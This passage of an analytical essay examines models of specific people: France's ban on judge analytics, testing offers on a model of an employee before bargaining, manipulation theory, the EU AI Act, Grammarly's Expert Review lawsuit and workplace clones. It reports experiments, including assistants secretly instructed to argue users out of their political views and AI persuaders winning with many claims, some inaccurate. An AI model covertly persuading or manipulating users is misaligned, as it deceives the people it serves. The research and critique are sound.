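A forbidden purpose is enough for the offence, even if nobody publishes the prediction, acts on it or harms the judge. So someone who trains a model on a named judge's decisions to predict the next one seems to commit the offence by training it, and deleting the model unused wouldn't change that. But the ban concerns identity data, so it doesn't seem to cover a model that predicts how a court will rule without using its judges' names. It presumably also doesn't cover a lawyer who knows from twenty years of hearings that a certain judge hates late filings and tells a client so. French law therefore treats software and human experience differently,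 and according to the parity argument, we have no reason to do that.

The lawmakers' reasons, however, had little to do with any wrong in an unused model. Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that would show one judge to be harsher than another, or to side more often with women than with men. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, the pseudonymous developer pommedeterresautee, who worked on SupraLegem, a French project that analysed court decisions, describes the official inquiry that preceded the law. Its members feared that people would use profiles of judges to target them, run personal campaigns against them or shop around for a favourable court. They also feared that the courts would lose authority if the public thought that a case depended on who heard it. The law bans modelling as a precaution against these effects of using or publishing the predictions.

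The domination argument also gives this ban limited support. Ana's manager had power over her, but judges have power over the people who want to predict them. The ban is meant to prevent statistics such as one showing that a judge sides more often with women than with men, yet a man who suspected that judge of bias would want to see that statistic. However, the litigants best able to pay for such predictions are often powerful themselves, and judges are less independent if they expect a personal campaign against them after every unpopular ruling.

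In June 2025, two unions representing French judges and court staff, UNSA services judiciaires and Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), wrote that generative AI was increasing the dangers of the published decisions. They had been warning since before the 2019 law that names were not being removed systematically. As long as the names stay online, judges are in much the same position as Ana after the deletion, because anyone willing to ignore the ban can build the model in an afternoon.

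## Using the model to influence the person it describes

Suppose the company owes Ana a €3,000 bonus and her manager wants to pay less. Before calling her, the manager tries out offers on the model. The manager words an offer of €1,200 several ways, and each time the model predicts that Ana would refuse. On the fortieth attempt, the manager opens with a remark about how hard the year has been for the whole team, and the model predicts that she would accept. The manager then calls Ana and makes her the same offer in the same words.

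People have always chosen their words to suit the listener. The model also lets the manager make thirty-nine failed attempts with almost no effort and without Ana ever hearing about them. How much she should worry depends on how well this testing works.

### Searching for the message that works

An operator writes many messages or offers, or has a language model write them. The operator then tests each one on the person-specific model and sends the target only the one with the highest predicted success.

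The operator gains little if the messages barely differ in their real effect on the target, or if the model ranks them badly. Suppose the real effects of the possible messages on Ana's chance of agreeing follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a perfect model would find a message about 5 points better than a typical one. If the predictions also follow a bell curve, the expected gain from an imperfect model is:

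gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between predicted and real effects, s is the standard deviation of the real effects, and m is how many standard deviations the top prediction lies above the average one. When r is 0.2, the gain from 100 messages falls from 5 points to 1. Trying 10,000 messages instead raises m only from 2.5 to about 3.9, and the gain to about 1.5 points. Doubling r would increase the gain more than trying a hundred times as many messages.

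The operator will also tend to overestimate the winning message, because picking the highest score favours messages that the model overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If the predictions are the real effects plus random noise, a correlation of 0.2 between the two means that the predictions vary five times as much as the real effects. The top-scoring message out of 100 would then have a predicted advantage of about 25 points and a real one of about 1. A very long search may even find wordings that score well only because of a quirk in the software and would just puzzle Ana.

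The twins discussed earlier were very poor at predicting which people would respond to a particular wording. But searching for the best message for one person means ranking wordings for that person, and general knowledge of people may be enough for much of that. So we have to ask how much the person's data adds to what any good persuader could achieve without it.

### What personal data adds to persuasion

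The full method is to build a detailed model of a person, try messages on the model, and then use the most effective message on that same person. The experiments below test parts of this method separately, and none combines all the steps.

The closest example of using a predictive model to influence the person it describes is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers trained a separate program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In some conditions, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The program helped select persuasive messages, but it modelled people in general rather than a particular person. Selecting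 replies this way moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with open-weight models. The average gain with commercial models was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some chatbots information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political facts. This added 0.43 points on average, and none of the methods they tried added more than 1 point. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

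An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81% higher for GPT-4 with these facts than for a human opponent without them. For GPT-4 without the facts, the odds were 22% higher, too small a difference to rule out chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the facts.

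The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. That result came from a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in an *Author Correction*. The estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment was too small to tell whether the facts helped.

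Other work from that period had more positive results for tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, from 2024, reports that messages that ChatGPT tailored to psychological traits, such as personality or moral values, influenced attitudes and intended behaviour in marketing, politics and health. But a trait describes only a little of a person. Six demographic facts describe even less, and models built from such facts barely beat guessing the most common answer. Years of Ana's messages might add much more, but we can't tell how much from these experiments.

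An AI system can be very persuasive without knowing its listener well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions who had helped to choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI's advantage was still 4.1 points.

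The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from an average of about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones across the human and AI conditions. The number of claims also predicted persuasion well across those conditions, and a speaker can make many claims without knowing anything about the listener.

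In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, while the AI increased it by 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new £1. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found, in experiments with 19,145 participants, that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

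In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to bring up a political issue. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

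The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a ballot question, these shifts would have been about 21 percentage points and 1 point, and the smaller shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did usually read a sentence or two about it. The covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

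Many participants had imported a summary of their preferences from another AI service, but Velez and colleagues didn't use these summaries to test messages on a model of each person. They did predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade each participant, by rerunning that person's earlier conversations with the covert instruction. The third of users with the most predicted openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Predicting when someone will raise a subject is evidently easier than predicting what will change their mind about it.

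This result is reassuring about chatbots that try to slip politics into an answer about a recipe, but less so for Ana. She wants her bonus and has to respond to any offer, so her manager doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. The manager also doesn't need to change Ana's mind about anything to pay her less, only to know the lowest sum she would accept.

### What an accurate model is worth in a bargain

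A buyer would pay up to 900 for something that costs the seller nothing to produce. The seller knows only that similar buyers' limits are spread evenly between 500 and 1,000, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. At a price p in that range, the chance of a sale is (1,000 − p)/500, so the expected revenue is p(1,000 − p)/500, which is 500 at a price of 500, 480 at 600 and 375 at 750. The best price for the seller is therefore 500, and the buyer gains 400.

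With an accurate model of this buyer, the seller can test higher and higher prices and find that the model predicts a refusal of anything above 900. The seller then asks the real buyer for 880, leaving a little room so that the deal still looks worthwhile. The seller has told no lies, and the buyer accepts and is still 20 better off than without the purchase.

An error in the model helps the buyer. Suppose its estimate can be off by up to 100 in either direction, with every error equally likely. An estimate of 900 then means the buyer's limit is between 800 and 1,000. If the seller still asks 880, four in ten such buyers will refuse, and the expected takings are 528, hardly more than without the model. The seller now does best to ask 800.

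| What the seller knows | Best price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The limit lies between 500 and 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| The limit is within 100 of 900 | 800 | 100 |
| The limit is 900 | 880 | 20 |

Current models are poor at predicting the choices people make with real money, so today's sellers are probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. A retailer with a complete record of what someone has bought and refused might predict that person's choices better.

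The buyer is 380 worse off than in the first case, but it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her. She gained 400 in the first case because the seller didn't know her limit, and she had no right to keep the seller ignorant. If she had been the one with the model and had made the offer, she could have discovered that the seller would accept almost any price and offered 20. Some buyers would benefit from the seller having a model. If limits ranged from 0 to 1,000, a seller without models would still ask 500, and someone who could pay only 300 would go without. A seller with a model of that person could sell to them for 280.

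The buyer's best complaint is about how the seller learned her limit. Each side in a bargain expects the other to guess its limit, so guessing is fair. But people normally guess by making offers, and each offer also reveals something about the person making it. A seller who drops from 880 to 700 has shown that 880 was a bluff. With the model, the seller can test a hundred offers without revealing anything to the buyer. If the seller also built the model from the buyer's private messages to friends, using it resembles reading her letters before the negotiation, which most people would call cheating.

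How useful the model is also depends on whether the person can go elsewhere. If two sellers offered a buyer the same thing and both had accurate models of her, each would undercut the other, and knowing the most she would pay would help them little. An accurate model is most useful against someone who has no alternative, like Ana, who can't take her claim for a bonus to a different employer.

Ana's case also differs from the sale because she is owed €3,000, whereas the buyer had no claim to any particular share of the 900. If she settles for €1,200, she loses €1,800 she was owed. A manager who knew that the company owed her the full amount would wrong her by talking her down to €1,200, even if the figure were a lucky guess. The model only makes the manager more likely to succeed. If it were unclear what the company owed her, a hard bargain might be fair, and her complaint would have to be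 about how the manager got her to agree.

### When influence becomes manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the best-known account of manipulation by software, defines manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people think or feel. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to their judgment, and coercion removes their acceptable options. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation doesn't require a false belief. One of their examples is the messages that the taxi app Uber sent to drivers who tried to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The driver could see the message, and the sum may have been correct, but the driver might not have noticed that the target was arbitrary and that the message relied on people's tendency to chase goals.

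The manager's remark about the team is similar. If it works because Ana can't bear to seem selfish towards her old colleagues, it exploits a weakness, and she doesn't know the manager chose it for that reason. But a hidden search doesn't make every message manipulative, just as redrafting a letter forty times to make it clear doesn't manipulate the person who receives it. Suppose the search had shown that Ana would settle for €2,900 if the manager enclosed the calculation. She wouldn't know about that search either, but the message would give her a better basis for deciding.

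The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a well-known difficulty for accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. Some philosophers reply that only the intention behind the influence needs to be hidden. Others define manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion. This definition would cover a manager who invents a deadline because their search shows that Ana gives in whenever she has to answer by five o'clock.

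A third approach treats manipulation as trickery. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. For example, the manager might think Ana has nothing to feel guilty about but try to make her feel guilty anyway. This account fits a manager who plans the remark about the team, but not one who uses whichever wording scores highest. The second manager may not know why the wording works, and so may not intend to make Ana feel anything she shouldn't.

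It would be odd if a manager could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting software find the weak spot. The philosopher Michael Klenk's proposal handles this case better. He argues that manipulators choose a form of influence because it works and are careless about whether it shows the other person good reasons. An operator who searches for the message with the highest predicted success is careless in this way, unless they also check the winning message and reject it if it gives the target no good reason to agree. The chatbots that drafted many replies and sent the most persuasive one mostly produced arguments and facts, but with the open-weight models this selection also slightly increased the share of false claims.

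The manager might answer that the offer needed some wording, and that no wording is neutral. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, make a similar argument about a surgeon who has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones is travelling to a job interview on an underground train so packed that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse what Jones did, and the need to choose some wording likewise doesn't excuse choosing one because it will make Ana feel guilty.

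Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation does to its victim. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* accepts that it can cost people money but considers the deeper harm to be the challenge to their autonomy, their capacity to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it. This seems right about Ana. She may feel the tug of the remark, think it over and accept anyway because she wants the dispute to end, or she may laugh and refuse. Even if she refuses, the manager has still tried to use her loyalty to her colleagues against her, and she could reasonably resent it. Her complaint is stronger if she bases it on what the manager did rather than on a claim that she lost control of her decision.

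### Rehearsing for a real meeting

Chess is a useful test because everyone accepts that players try to exploit each other's weaknesses and conceal their plans. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a player who sets a superhuman chess engine against a model of an opponent, to discover weaknesses that no human would have thought to look for. This meets most of the conditions for hidden influence, but the opponent entered a contest in which everyone prepares this way as far as they can. The remaining complaint is that it's unfair if only one player can get such a model. Organisers also object that too much information about competitors' strategies makes the play less varied, and some already limit how much competitors can learn about each other.

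An interviewer hasn't agreed to such a contest. Candidates and interviewers partly want the same thing, and a candidate who learns from a model which of her projects to describe may help the interviewer choose well. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine that she also learns from it that the interviewer loves baseball, owns two dogs and went through a difficult divorce. A candidate who steers the conversation towards these subjects gains goodwill that has nothing to do with the job. The interviewer takes the rapport as evidence of what she would be like as a colleague, when it only shows that she prepared well. This also harms the employer and the other candidates.

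The same preparation seems worse before a first date, even though neither person is trying to defeat the other. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare it to the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives the same day and uses each repetition to perfect his approach to a colleague. It differs from asking a mutual friend what to talk about, as people have always done, because a friend can refuse to help or tell the other person, and won't rehearse the date hundreds of times. Two people on a date also learn whether they can trust each other partly by taking small risks, such as telling a joke that may fall flat. Someone who has already tested every joke on a model only appears to take that risk.

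One test is how the target would react if they knew. A chess player who learns that an opponent has practised against a model of them can still play, and may well do the same. Someone who learned that their date had rehearsed on a model of them would probably leave. The test is imperfect because a fair bargainer also has secrets that would spoil the deal if revealed. But both bargainers know the other has such secrets, whereas the person on the date thinks the charm is spontaneous.

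Governments also rehearse their dealings with foreign leaders. In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The aim is much older than chatbots. Before the Camp David talks of 1978, President Jimmy Carter studied CIA profiles of the Israeli and Egyptian leaders, Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. Heads of government expect to be studied this way, have intelligence services of their own, and negotiate for their countries rather than themselves. If a rehearsal helps negotiators find terms that prevent a war, the leader on the other side has little reason to object. Using one to find a way to frighten or flatter that leader into a bad treaty is harder to defend, mainly because of the harm to the leader's citizens.

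Errors are also more dangerous here than in a job interview. If a government tries a hundred threats on a model of a rival and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of making the rival back down, it is especially likely to pick one whose effect the model has overestimated. The rival may then not back down, whereas a seller who makes the same mistake only loses a sale.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

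The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

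The same article bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. Most of the weaknesses that a model of a specific person might reveal, such as a fear of seeming selfish, are not on that list, so exploiting them would have to fall under the general ban on manipulative techniques. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it can, because their examples of banned practices include a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and thereby causes significant harm.

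The seller who asks 880 probably violates neither ban. The buyer knows what she is buying and what it costs, so the seller has not impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A different EU rule, in force since 2022, requires businesses that sell to consumers online to tell them when an automated system has personalised the price, but the businesses don't have to say what the price would otherwise have been.

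Ana's case is less clear. A court would have to decide whether losing €1,800 is significant harm, and whether a remark about a hard year appreciably impaired her judgment. The manager could also argue that the AI system did not use any technique on her, because a human made the call. That argument would be much weaker if an automated negotiator had delivered the model's winning message. The Act would not help the person on the date, since it doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also exempts systems used only for national security.

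To win, Ana would need to show that she would not otherwise have accepted €1,200. People can rarely prove such a thing about themselves, but a message search leaves evidence if the operator keeps the transcripts. The manager's transcripts would show that the model predicted Ana would refuse a plain offer of €1,200 but accept it after the remark about the team. They would be strong evidence of what the manager was trying to do, but weaker evidence of how Ana would have answered the plain offer, because the model may have been wrong about her.

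## Letting the model speak or work in the person's place

Ana's manager connects the model to the team chat, where it introduces itself as Ana's digital avatar. A former colleague asks whether Ana promised a client a discount last spring. The model answers, in her usual brisk style, that she did. Ana doesn't hear about the exchange.

A digital duplicate is a model of a specific person that talks or acts as that person, and it affects them by taking their place. If Ana's duplicate gives a wrong answer about the discount, colleagues may blame her for a promise she never made. If the answer is right, the company gets for free something it might have paid her to look up, and a colleague who used to phone her has one less reason to call.

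A more accurate copy of Ana misrepresents her less, but it also exposes more of what she thinks and makes it easier to do without her.

### Advice under real writers' names

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly added a tool called Expert Review for subscribers paying $12 a month. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), a legal complaint by the journalist Julia Angwin, describes how it worked. When a user uploaded a text, the tool displayed "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Comments such as "Lead with personal stake" appeared under her name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button that inserted sample text.

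The other experts included the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Angwin says that Grammarly didn't ask her or hundreds of others for permission. She found out from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had discovered that he was one of the experts too. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes her calling the product "a deepfake of my mind".

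On 11 March 2026, two days after Newton's article, Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool had used without consent. She complains that she lost control over the commercial use of her name and that nobody paid her for it. She also complains that users would credit her with advice she had no part in and might disagree with. A student who followed it and got a bad grade could blame her.

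Some of the advice given under her name would have embarrassed any journalist. According to the Authors Guild, one suggestion was to include an anecdote about a fictional person, which she called "a deception that could end my career". In LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026), she also says the edits credited to her made sentences "worse, more complex".

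Superhuman announced the tool's withdrawal on the day Angwin sued, shortly before she filed. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the tool used public information from other companies' language models to offer suggestions inspired by the experts' published work. He called the experts' criticism valid and apologised, but also said that few people had used the tool and that the legal claims were "without merit". The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl in New York, and Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling as of June 2026.

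Being inspired by someone is normally harmless. Editors may read Angwin's articles and pass on what they learned, but they don't usually put her name on each comment. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' names to make the AI's feedback feel more credible. He had spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for a different company's chatbot, which quotes him word for word under a contract. Grammarly had no need for the names unless they made customers value the comments more, and in that case it was selling other people's reputations.

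### A recognisable voice without the judgment

Mehrotra's account suggests that Expert Review relied mostly on information about each writer that general language models already contained. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested this way of imitating people against a more careful one. The Mimeo tool collects a named expert's public work, checks quotations against the source texts, and writes a file that an AI agent reads before it starts a task. Kassis compared four of these files with three alternatives: profiles that a language model wrote without looking up sources, a one-line instruction to act as the expert, and no such instruction.

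One test had 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken. Neither the agent with no instruction nor the agent with mimeo's file ever credited an expert with a position other than the documented one. The agent with the one-line instruction did so in one to three answers, depending on which AI model graded them, and the agent with the profile written from memory did so in three or four. Kassis acknowledges that a difference of three answers in 20 could be due to chance, but all four graders found the same pattern. Telling a model to be someone seems to make it less likely to answer "I don't know" when asked what that person thinks.

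The imitations were also easy to recognise. AI judges read answers to short requests for advice and picked the expert from four names. For answers based on mimeo's files, they were right 63% to 92% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Answers based on the profiles written from memory were at least as recognisable. But Kassis found no evidence that any of the files made an agent's decisions more like the expert's. Agents found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks with or without a file, so a file could hardly have improved their results.

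A model that has a person's familiar voice but untested judgment is bad for that person. Readers will attribute its words to the person because of how they sound, and even a careless copy gets the sound right. A model of Ana that writes "Yep, 10% off, sorted" may convince her colleagues because she always wrote like that, even though the model has no record of the discount.

Better sources reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Kassis switched off mimeo's quotation check, two of the 36 quotations in its files were invented and credited to living people. With the check on, none of the 34 quotations was invented, but one was credited to the wrong source. Kassis also considers it an unresolved defect that the people in mimeo's public gallery cannot review, correct or remove their own files.

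If the copy were perfect, Ana would have a different complaint, which is that she couldn't control what it told people about her. If a colleague asked it what she thought of the new director, it would give her honest opinion, which she may have shared with one friend or never put into words. Ana herself could change the subject. She could also be tactful with the director and blunt with a friend, whereas the model might answer both in the same way.

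### From a joke to a workplace tool

The tool that Ana's manager would probably use, colleague.skill, began at least partly as a joke, though its creator has said he aimed to preserve the knowledge that is lost when a colleague leaves. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in Shanghai, wrote it in four hours and published it on 30 March 2026. Chen (2026), in *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security*, reports that its description called AI developers "traitors to the codebase" who would eventually automate themselves and everyone else. The description also promised to turn "cold farewells into warm skills".

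The tool accepts chat logs, emails, documents, screenshots and a short description of the person. According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), the user can add a corporate manner such as "ByteDance style", and the result is supposed to include the colleague's ways of avoiding blame. Zhou and colleagues explain that the user can run the whole package, only the part on how the person works, or only the part on how they communicate. An engineering team could therefore keep a former member's code-review checklist without imitating their jokes.

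Nobody has shown how well these packages work. Zhou and colleagues deny that the packages are faithful simulations, and don't claim that the packages improve anyone's work. They treat the project's popularity as evidence only of how widely it has spread.

The best-known workplace copy is of a former employee of the gaming company in Shandong, which built it with the employee's consent. Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that the company trained it on chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits. City News Service adds that the employee, a human resources specialist, found the copy "kind of fun", while a colleague called it "a bit dumb" because it could follow only simple instructions. Many internet users objected that the company had put years of someone's judgment back to work without a salary or the ability to resign again. That objection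 is an odd fit for this employee, who agreed and seems to have lost nothing, but it describes quite well what a good copy could do to someone who was never asked.

In *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han describe a video editor they call Li Yao, who had recorded voice-overs for her employer. Nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her that her voice was still in its ads, and she realised that the company had cloned it. She now spends evenings scrolling through short videos, taking screenshots of the ads and reporting them to platforms. The platforms delete the ads, but new versions quickly replace them.

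Other developers soon adapted Zhou's idea to copy bosses, academic supervisors and former partners. Ex.skill takes someone's chat history with an ex and imitates how the ex wrote, including cold one-word replies. According to City News Service, one review that became a meme came from a man who had uploaded 20GB of screenshots and paid $300 to run the tool, which told him that his ex had never loved him. Zhou and colleagues have since renamed their tool Distilly, and they now also offer it to people who want to hold on to family, old friends or a partner who is drifting away.

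The most controversial copy was of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese influencer known for blunt advice on university admissions, who died suddenly on 24 March 2026, aged 41. Soon afterwards, a package built from his livestreams, interviews and books was giving students advice in his style. The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reports that critics called this "cyber tomb raiding". Developers of several Zhang simulators said they resembled him 50% to 60%, though it isn't clear how they measured this. Besides the question of whether anyone could have consented on his behalf, a half-accurate copy puts living people at risk, because a student may choose a degree based on advice attributed to Zhang, who can no longer deny having given it.

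Some workers have tried to make themselves harder to copy. Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, released a tool that rewrites work documents so that they look complete but contain nothing useful for an AI to learn. It also keeps a private backup of the real expertise. Hou describes a test on advice for opening a feature article. The original advice was to begin with a character in a specific scene, whose dialogue or decision reveals the broader theme. In the rewritten version, this became a statement that an opening "can take different forms" depending on the desired effect.

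Deng's tool protects a worker against replacement by making the copy of her less faithful. But if the company leaves her name on the copy, she has a different complaint, because colleagues will get empty advice that appears to come from her. The tool works best for someone whose name the company intends to remove.

### Becoming less scarce

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have asked whether digital duplicates make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. According to the summary in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), Danaher and Nyholm argue that the answer depends on the kind of scarcity.

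People are instrumentally scarce because they can't serve many ends at once or go on serving them indefinitely. A tutor can teach only so many pupils in a week, but a copy of the tutor can teach many more. A duplicate can therefore increase the good a person does, though too many copies might reduce that good, as when sellers flood a market.

People are intrinsically scarce because each has an identity and a point of view that nobody else can have. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a conjoined twin who is always with you and sees nearly everything you see. Even this twin couldn't replace you if you died. They think a duplicate leaves this scarcity intact because it doesn't copy anyone's conscious point of view. A duplicate may even make time with the real person seem more special, much as recordings can make people keener to hear a singer live.

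The optimistic half of this argument assumes that the person controls the copy. Suppose Ana could freelance for her old team, answering 30 questions a week at €40 each and earning €1,200. A copy of equal quality could answer 300. If Ana owned it and charged €10 a question, she could earn €3,000. If the company owned it, the company would get the answers and Ana would get nothing. The copy would make her less scarce in both cases, but she would benefit only in the first. Wang Tianyu, a Chinese labour law scholar whom Luo and colleagues interviewed, likewise observes that each copy of a worker adds to the value of the company's data and may make the worker less employable.

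Losing income this way is a harm, but it doesn't follow that the company wronged her. If Ana had trained an apprentice who then took over her work for less money, her skill would also be less scarce, and she could hardly object. A company may also ask employees to write instructions for their successors, and pay them for the time. The case against copying Ana has to be that she never agreed to teach a replacement. She wrote her messages to get through the working day, and her salary paid for that day's work. It is unclear whether it also paid for the skill her messages revealed, since the company gave her much of the experience that produced it. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) points out that it is often hard to tell what a worker learned from the organisation and what they developed for themselves.

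Sharing the gains with workers therefore seems fairer than banning the copies. Wang Tianyu suggests a "data dividend" that gives workers a share of the value their copied skills produce. The dividend would probably be small for copies that handle only routine questions, but those copies also replace little of the work a person could sell.

Chinese courts have begun to protect workers replaced by AI, though not specifically people whom a company has copied. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou, surnamed Wei, whose employer dismissed him with 41,000 yuan in severance after AI took over his work. The courts found the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan. Such rulings wouldn't help Ana, who left voluntarily.

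### What happens to relationships

Voinea and colleagues reply that Danaher and Nyholm overlook a third kind of scarcity. People have limited time and emotional energy, which restricts both how many relationships they can have and how deep each one can become. Voinea and colleagues call this relational scarcity.

Duplicates could ease the limit on how many people someone can interact with. An influencer's followers may get advice or entertainment from a duplicate when the influencer will never have time for them. But Voinea and colleagues argue that a duplicate can't directly deepen a relationship, because a close relationship has value in itself only when both people experience it. If my duplicate chats with my friend Eve, I haven't shared anything with her and may not even know what they talked about, and Eve has been talking to an imitation of me. A duplicate could still help indirectly,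 by handling routine conversations so that I have more time for Eve.

That last point also depends on who runs the duplicate. Someone who sends a copy to a dull meeting gains an hour to spend with a friend. Ana gains no time from the copy in the team chat, because she would have answered those questions only if somebody had phoned her, and now she loses the phone call. A colleague who calls about a discount may also ask how her new job is going, and acquaintances often stay in touch through such small requests. Nobody owes Ana these calls, so the colleague who asks the copy doesn't wrong her. Her loss is slight, but it would be much greater if her daughter started using a copy in the same way.

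A model can also change how people think of the person it copies. If the model of Ana gives curt replies to a new employee who has never met her, that employee may avoid her at a conference a year later. A similar harm is the most likely one in the earlier case of students who abuse a model of their teaching assistant. They may get used to treating that voice with contempt and bring the same attitude to class with the real assistant.

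### Whether an honest label is enough

The copy in the team chat says that it is a digital avatar, so nobody takes its messages for Ana's own. This disclosure removes one wrong, the deception of her colleagues, and makes them less likely to blame her for the copy's mistakes. But it doesn't give her back any work or prevent people from treating the answers as hers. As Qian and Yu write, the output of such a copy can "stand in for the person", who usually has no way to correct it. If the avatar says it remembers a discount, a colleague will probably conclude that Ana gave one, because the company put her name on the avatar.

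But a rule against all labelled imitation would forbid practices that seem to wrong no one. Teachers ask what Hume would have said about a modern problem, and comedians impersonate living politicians. An editor may tell a young reporter, "Angwin would ask you who gets hurt." The editor is making a claim about Angwin's known views, takes responsibility for it, and can defend it if the reporter disagrees. Expert Review produced such claims automatically for paying strangers, and no one checked whether Angwin held the views.

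The wording of the label also matters. Readers could take "Inspired by Julia Angwin" to mean that she approved the comment, and her complaint alleges that Grammarly designed the tool to give that impression. The label "A computer's guess, which Julia Angwin has not seen" would be much less likely to mislead them, but Grammarly would probably sell fewer subscriptions with it.

A label alone would not make the arrangement fair to Ana. The avatar could also cite the message behind each answer, or indicate when there is none, so that colleagues could judge the evidence. Better still, the manager could remove her name and manner and keep only the part of the package on how she did the job. Nobody would then hold her responsible for the avatar's answers, though she could still object to the use of her labour.

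### Private use that the target never discovers

Suppose a former colleague downloads the model of Ana, insults it every evening, and later uses it for sexual role-play. He tells nobody, the records stay on his computer, and Ana never finds out. The model feels nothing, its output deceives nobody, and Ana's work and friendships go on as before.

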